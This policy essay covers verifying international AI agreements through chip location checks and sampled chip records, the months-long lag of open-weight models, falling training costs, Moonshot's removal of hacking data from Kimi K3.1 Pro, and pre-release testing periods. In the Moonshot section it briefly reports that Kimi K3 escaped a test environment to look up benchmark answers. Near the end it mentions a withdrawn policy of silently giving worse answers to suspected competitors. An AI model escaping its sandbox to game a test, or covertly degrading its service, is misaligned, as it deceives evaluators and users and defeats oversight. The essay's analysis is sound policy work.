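Some researchers would like chips to help verify an agreement between states. Their simplest proposal is to confirm where a chip is. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a trusted server within four milliseconds, round trip, must be within 600 kilometres of it. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to China. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips. But a location check would not show whether a Chinese company was renting the chip.

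A more ambitious plan would check what chips have been doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional records of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the records from a random sample of chips with the developer's account of its training runs. If a fraction f of all chips took part in a forbidden run, a sample of k chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

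Suppose a country has declared a million chips and uses 30,000 of them for a secret run. Inspectors who sample 100 chips have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the run uses 760 chips, that chance falls to 7 percent, and inspectors would have to sample almost 4,000 chips to reach 95 percent. This kind of verification therefore suits a limit on very large runs, and becomes less effective as smaller runs become dangerous.

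Inspectors also can't sample a chip they don't know about. TSMC's production records could show how many chips left its factories, as producers' reports did for CFCs, but they don't cover SMIC's output. Millions of chips already in use lack the necessary features. Developers can also spread reinforcement learning over distant sites more easily than pretraining, which makes inspection harder. Even with a perfect record of computation, someone would still have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

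The hardest problem may be trust in the chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door." Nvidia denied that it did. Under an agreement, Beijing would need assurance that OpenAI and Anthropic were complying, and Washington would need the same assurance about DeepSeek. Neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device that the other designed. Engineers from both countries could develop one together and inspect it before manufacture, but that would take years.

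## Open-weight models and developers outside the group

Chip inspections could at best show who is training a large model. They can't control an open-weight model, which people can download, run and alter without agreeing to any rule. A rule that covers six companies can therefore contain a dangerous capability only until somebody releases an open-weight model that has it.

### How far behind the leaders they are

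Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a closed model on the market first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached its level. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so it had reached 93 days by December 3. On that date, Kimi scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

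The lag between open-weight models and the leaders has no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the leaders' best internal systems.

Other measurements give longer lags for open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

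| What is compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public ones, as Epoch AI also suspects. The estimate of three months is therefore probably too low for general capability, and a regulator worried about hacking should plan on six or seven months.

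Most of the leading open-weight models come from four Chinese companies: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba has released the weights of some Qwen models but only sells access to others, such as Qwen3-Max. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, mostly for smaller models. American law applies to Amazon and OpenAI whether or not they publish weights, but it doesn't apply to many of the people who download their models.

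### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Followers can catch up because reaching a given capability costs less each year. One main reason is that developers find better training methods and data. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* credits such changes with making Kimi K3, released in July, about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Another main reason is that chips improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that hardware performance per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year.

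The third reason is distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 percent of the training computation. A follower can train a student without paying to train the teacher, but this makes followers dependent on leaders. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

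If the cost of a capability starts at C and falls by a factor of r each year, it will be C/rᵗ after t years. With r = 3, a billion-dollar capability will cost about $37 million after three years. That rate is close to the estimate Goldstein and Salib used, a halving every eight months. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's statistical analysis of frontier models finds that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the billion-dollar capability would cost about $4.6 million after three years.

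| Yearly fall in computation | Basis | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $500 million | $125 million | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Older estimates | $333 million | $37 million | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI's statistical analysis | $167 million | $4.6 million | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | $100 million | $1 million | 2 years |
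| 60-fold | High estimate for catching up | $17 million | $4,600 | 1.1 years |

The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The estimate averages over many capability levels, each with its own trend, and it is hard to believe that the rate would hold for three years. But the other estimates are rough too, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the fall in computation needed for a given capability directly from individual models, the results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable.

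DeepSeek's V3 provides a rough lower limit. It outperformed GPT-4 after 21 months with about a sixth of the computation, so the computation needed for a given level of performance fell at least 2.8-fold a year. A more recent pair in Epoch AI's data is a poor guide to the yearly rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with about 1/86 of the estimated training computation. But this compares an efficient company with an apparently wasteful one, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. The pair is also another example of compute thresholds sorting models badly, since Grok 4 is well above the American threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below the lower European one.

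The table counts only computation and keeps its price constant. If chips also become 1.3 times cheaper each year, the sixfold annual reduction becomes 7.8-fold and the cost after three years falls to $2.1 million. But spending on salaries and failed experiments doesn't fall as fast, and Epoch AI explains that some improvements save more in larger training runs, so a small developer may not get the full benefit. Even if costs fall only threefold a year, a capability that only a few companies can afford today would be affordable for many more in three or four years.

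### Rules on the newest capability and on a fixed one

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer can do more with the same money.

Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on a model, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls sixfold a year. The largest can afford a $1 billion model today. The second can afford an equally capable one after 1.3 years, and the third after 2.6 years. By then, the largest developer's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, so the three remain in the same order even though all have improved.

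A rule on the newest capability would always cover only the largest developer. A rule on a fixed dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, would cover one developer at first and have to cover all three within 2.6 years. A compute threshold for that rule would have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach the capability. At the sixfold annual rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, about a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that regulation based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

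Having few developers at the frontier helps only temporarily with any given danger, but it can still give governments a warning. The largest developer usually reaches a dangerous capability first. If evaluators at that company find the capability and tell the government, the government knows roughly what other developers will have some months later.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June. Published weights are a file that others can download and run on their own computers. Barnett puts the largest open models at around one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can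 run the finished model.

If the European Commission ordered the recall of an open-weight model, the developer could stop distributing copies, but thousands of people might already have one and could train it further to remove its safeguards. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A rule on open weights therefore has to take effect before publication. Even before release, a developer that wanted to destroy a model this dangerous would struggle to prove to other countries that no copy remained.

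### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has not signed the White House accord, but it withheld something from its latest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on later training.

Kimi K3 had already worried governments. It scored 32 percent when American and British government testers measured its ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), according to NIST, the US standards agency. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

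Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for K3. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and Moonshot published a model that solved more than twice as many of the tasks as K3, which had worried governments.

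Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own count it succeeded. The uncut Kimi would have beaten the 85.7 percent scored by DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, but the released version did not. An attacker can still use DeepSeek's model, though. If each developer only tries not to exceed the best model already available, the least cautious developer sets the level for all of them. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in Western companies' safety frameworks.

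The case does show that a developer can restrain itself without joining an agreement. Moonshot had reasons to do so, since K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers and the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. The restraint also cost Moonshot little revenue, because few paying customers need a model that writes exploits. K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. As with the American companies' limits on cryptography, Moonshot gave up a narrow ability that it had little wish to sell, so its restraint is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on general capability.

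Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the company's frank account of the cuts but points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights. Anyone could then test the released model, but not the uncut version. Outsiders can therefore verify how dangerous a model is more easily if it is open-weight than if it is closed, but only when it is too late to stop the release.

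### The case for open models

The main political argument for open models is that they keep a few companies from deciding who may use AI and for what. Mozilla, which built its browser to stop one company from controlling access to the web, sees the same danger in AI. Its examples of alternatives include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code. Konwinski's proposal for a research commons rests on a similar argument.

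Open models also make it easier to punish the leading developers. If businesses that depend on a closed model can switch to an open one that is a few months behind in capability, a regulator's threat to suspend the closed model is more believable.

Open-weight models also benefit outside researchers, who can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and publish the results without its developer's permission. For example, Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much capability can rise at a fixed perplexity.

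Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, when demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model. Export controls on chips may therefore encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights.

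Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape," though his employer competes with them. A more practical objection is that open weights spread power less than they seem to. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people must use it through a company with a data centre.

### What a delay can buy

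Supporters of limits on open release can argue that even a temporary delay helps, because a few months can be enough to repair a known weakness. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. When a model this capable is freely available, the developers have to deliver updates much faster. If they had known six months ahead that such a model was coming, they could have changed how they publish fixes.

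Encryption weaknesses are a harder case because they take longer to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI announced some in December. If open-weight models are only three months behind, one could find the same weaknesses by about March 2027, possibly before the two companies have finished replacing their own encryption. It may take somewhat longer, because the companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models.

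Delay is less useful against dangers that have no such repair. If nobody is working on a defence, another six months only postpones the harm. Delay also means that small organisations that can't afford the best closed models have to wait for tools that would help them find their own flaws. The case for delay is therefore strongest for specific abilities that defenders are already working to counter.

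### How rules could reach outsiders

Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on publishing model weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have applied to Moonshot. The most direct way to regulate Moonshot is through the Chinese government, which already has authority over it. Barnett thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, but would become harder to reach as AI development spread to more countries.

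Such an agreement could require a testing period before publication. Moonshot already leaves a short gap, having offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23 and published the weights 12 days later. If developers had to wait 90 days, government testers could examine the model while its developer could still withdraw it, and software companies could prepare. Developers would still be able to publish most models eventually, so supporters of openness would give up much less than under a ban. But a developer short of computing power would lose customers while it waited.

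Even without China's agreement, governments could regulate the cloud companies that run open models for paying customers. The companies could refuse to serve a model that had failed a safety test, or monitor how customers use it. These measures would cover many ordinary users of a three-trillion-parameter model, but not a criminal group or foreign government with its own servers.

The leading developers can also make distillation harder by restricting service to suspicious customers. Such restrictions could easily become a way to suppress competition, as shown by Anthropic's withdrawn policy of silently giving worse answers to suspected competitors.

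Barnett would go further and have governments track existing chips, keep the number of chipmakers low, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. He also expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would require limits on some AI research. He argues for starting early because nobody will know in advance when it becomes too late. These measures could keep the number of capable developers small for longer. They would also give the owners of those data centres more control over who can use AI, while supporters of open models want to spread that control.
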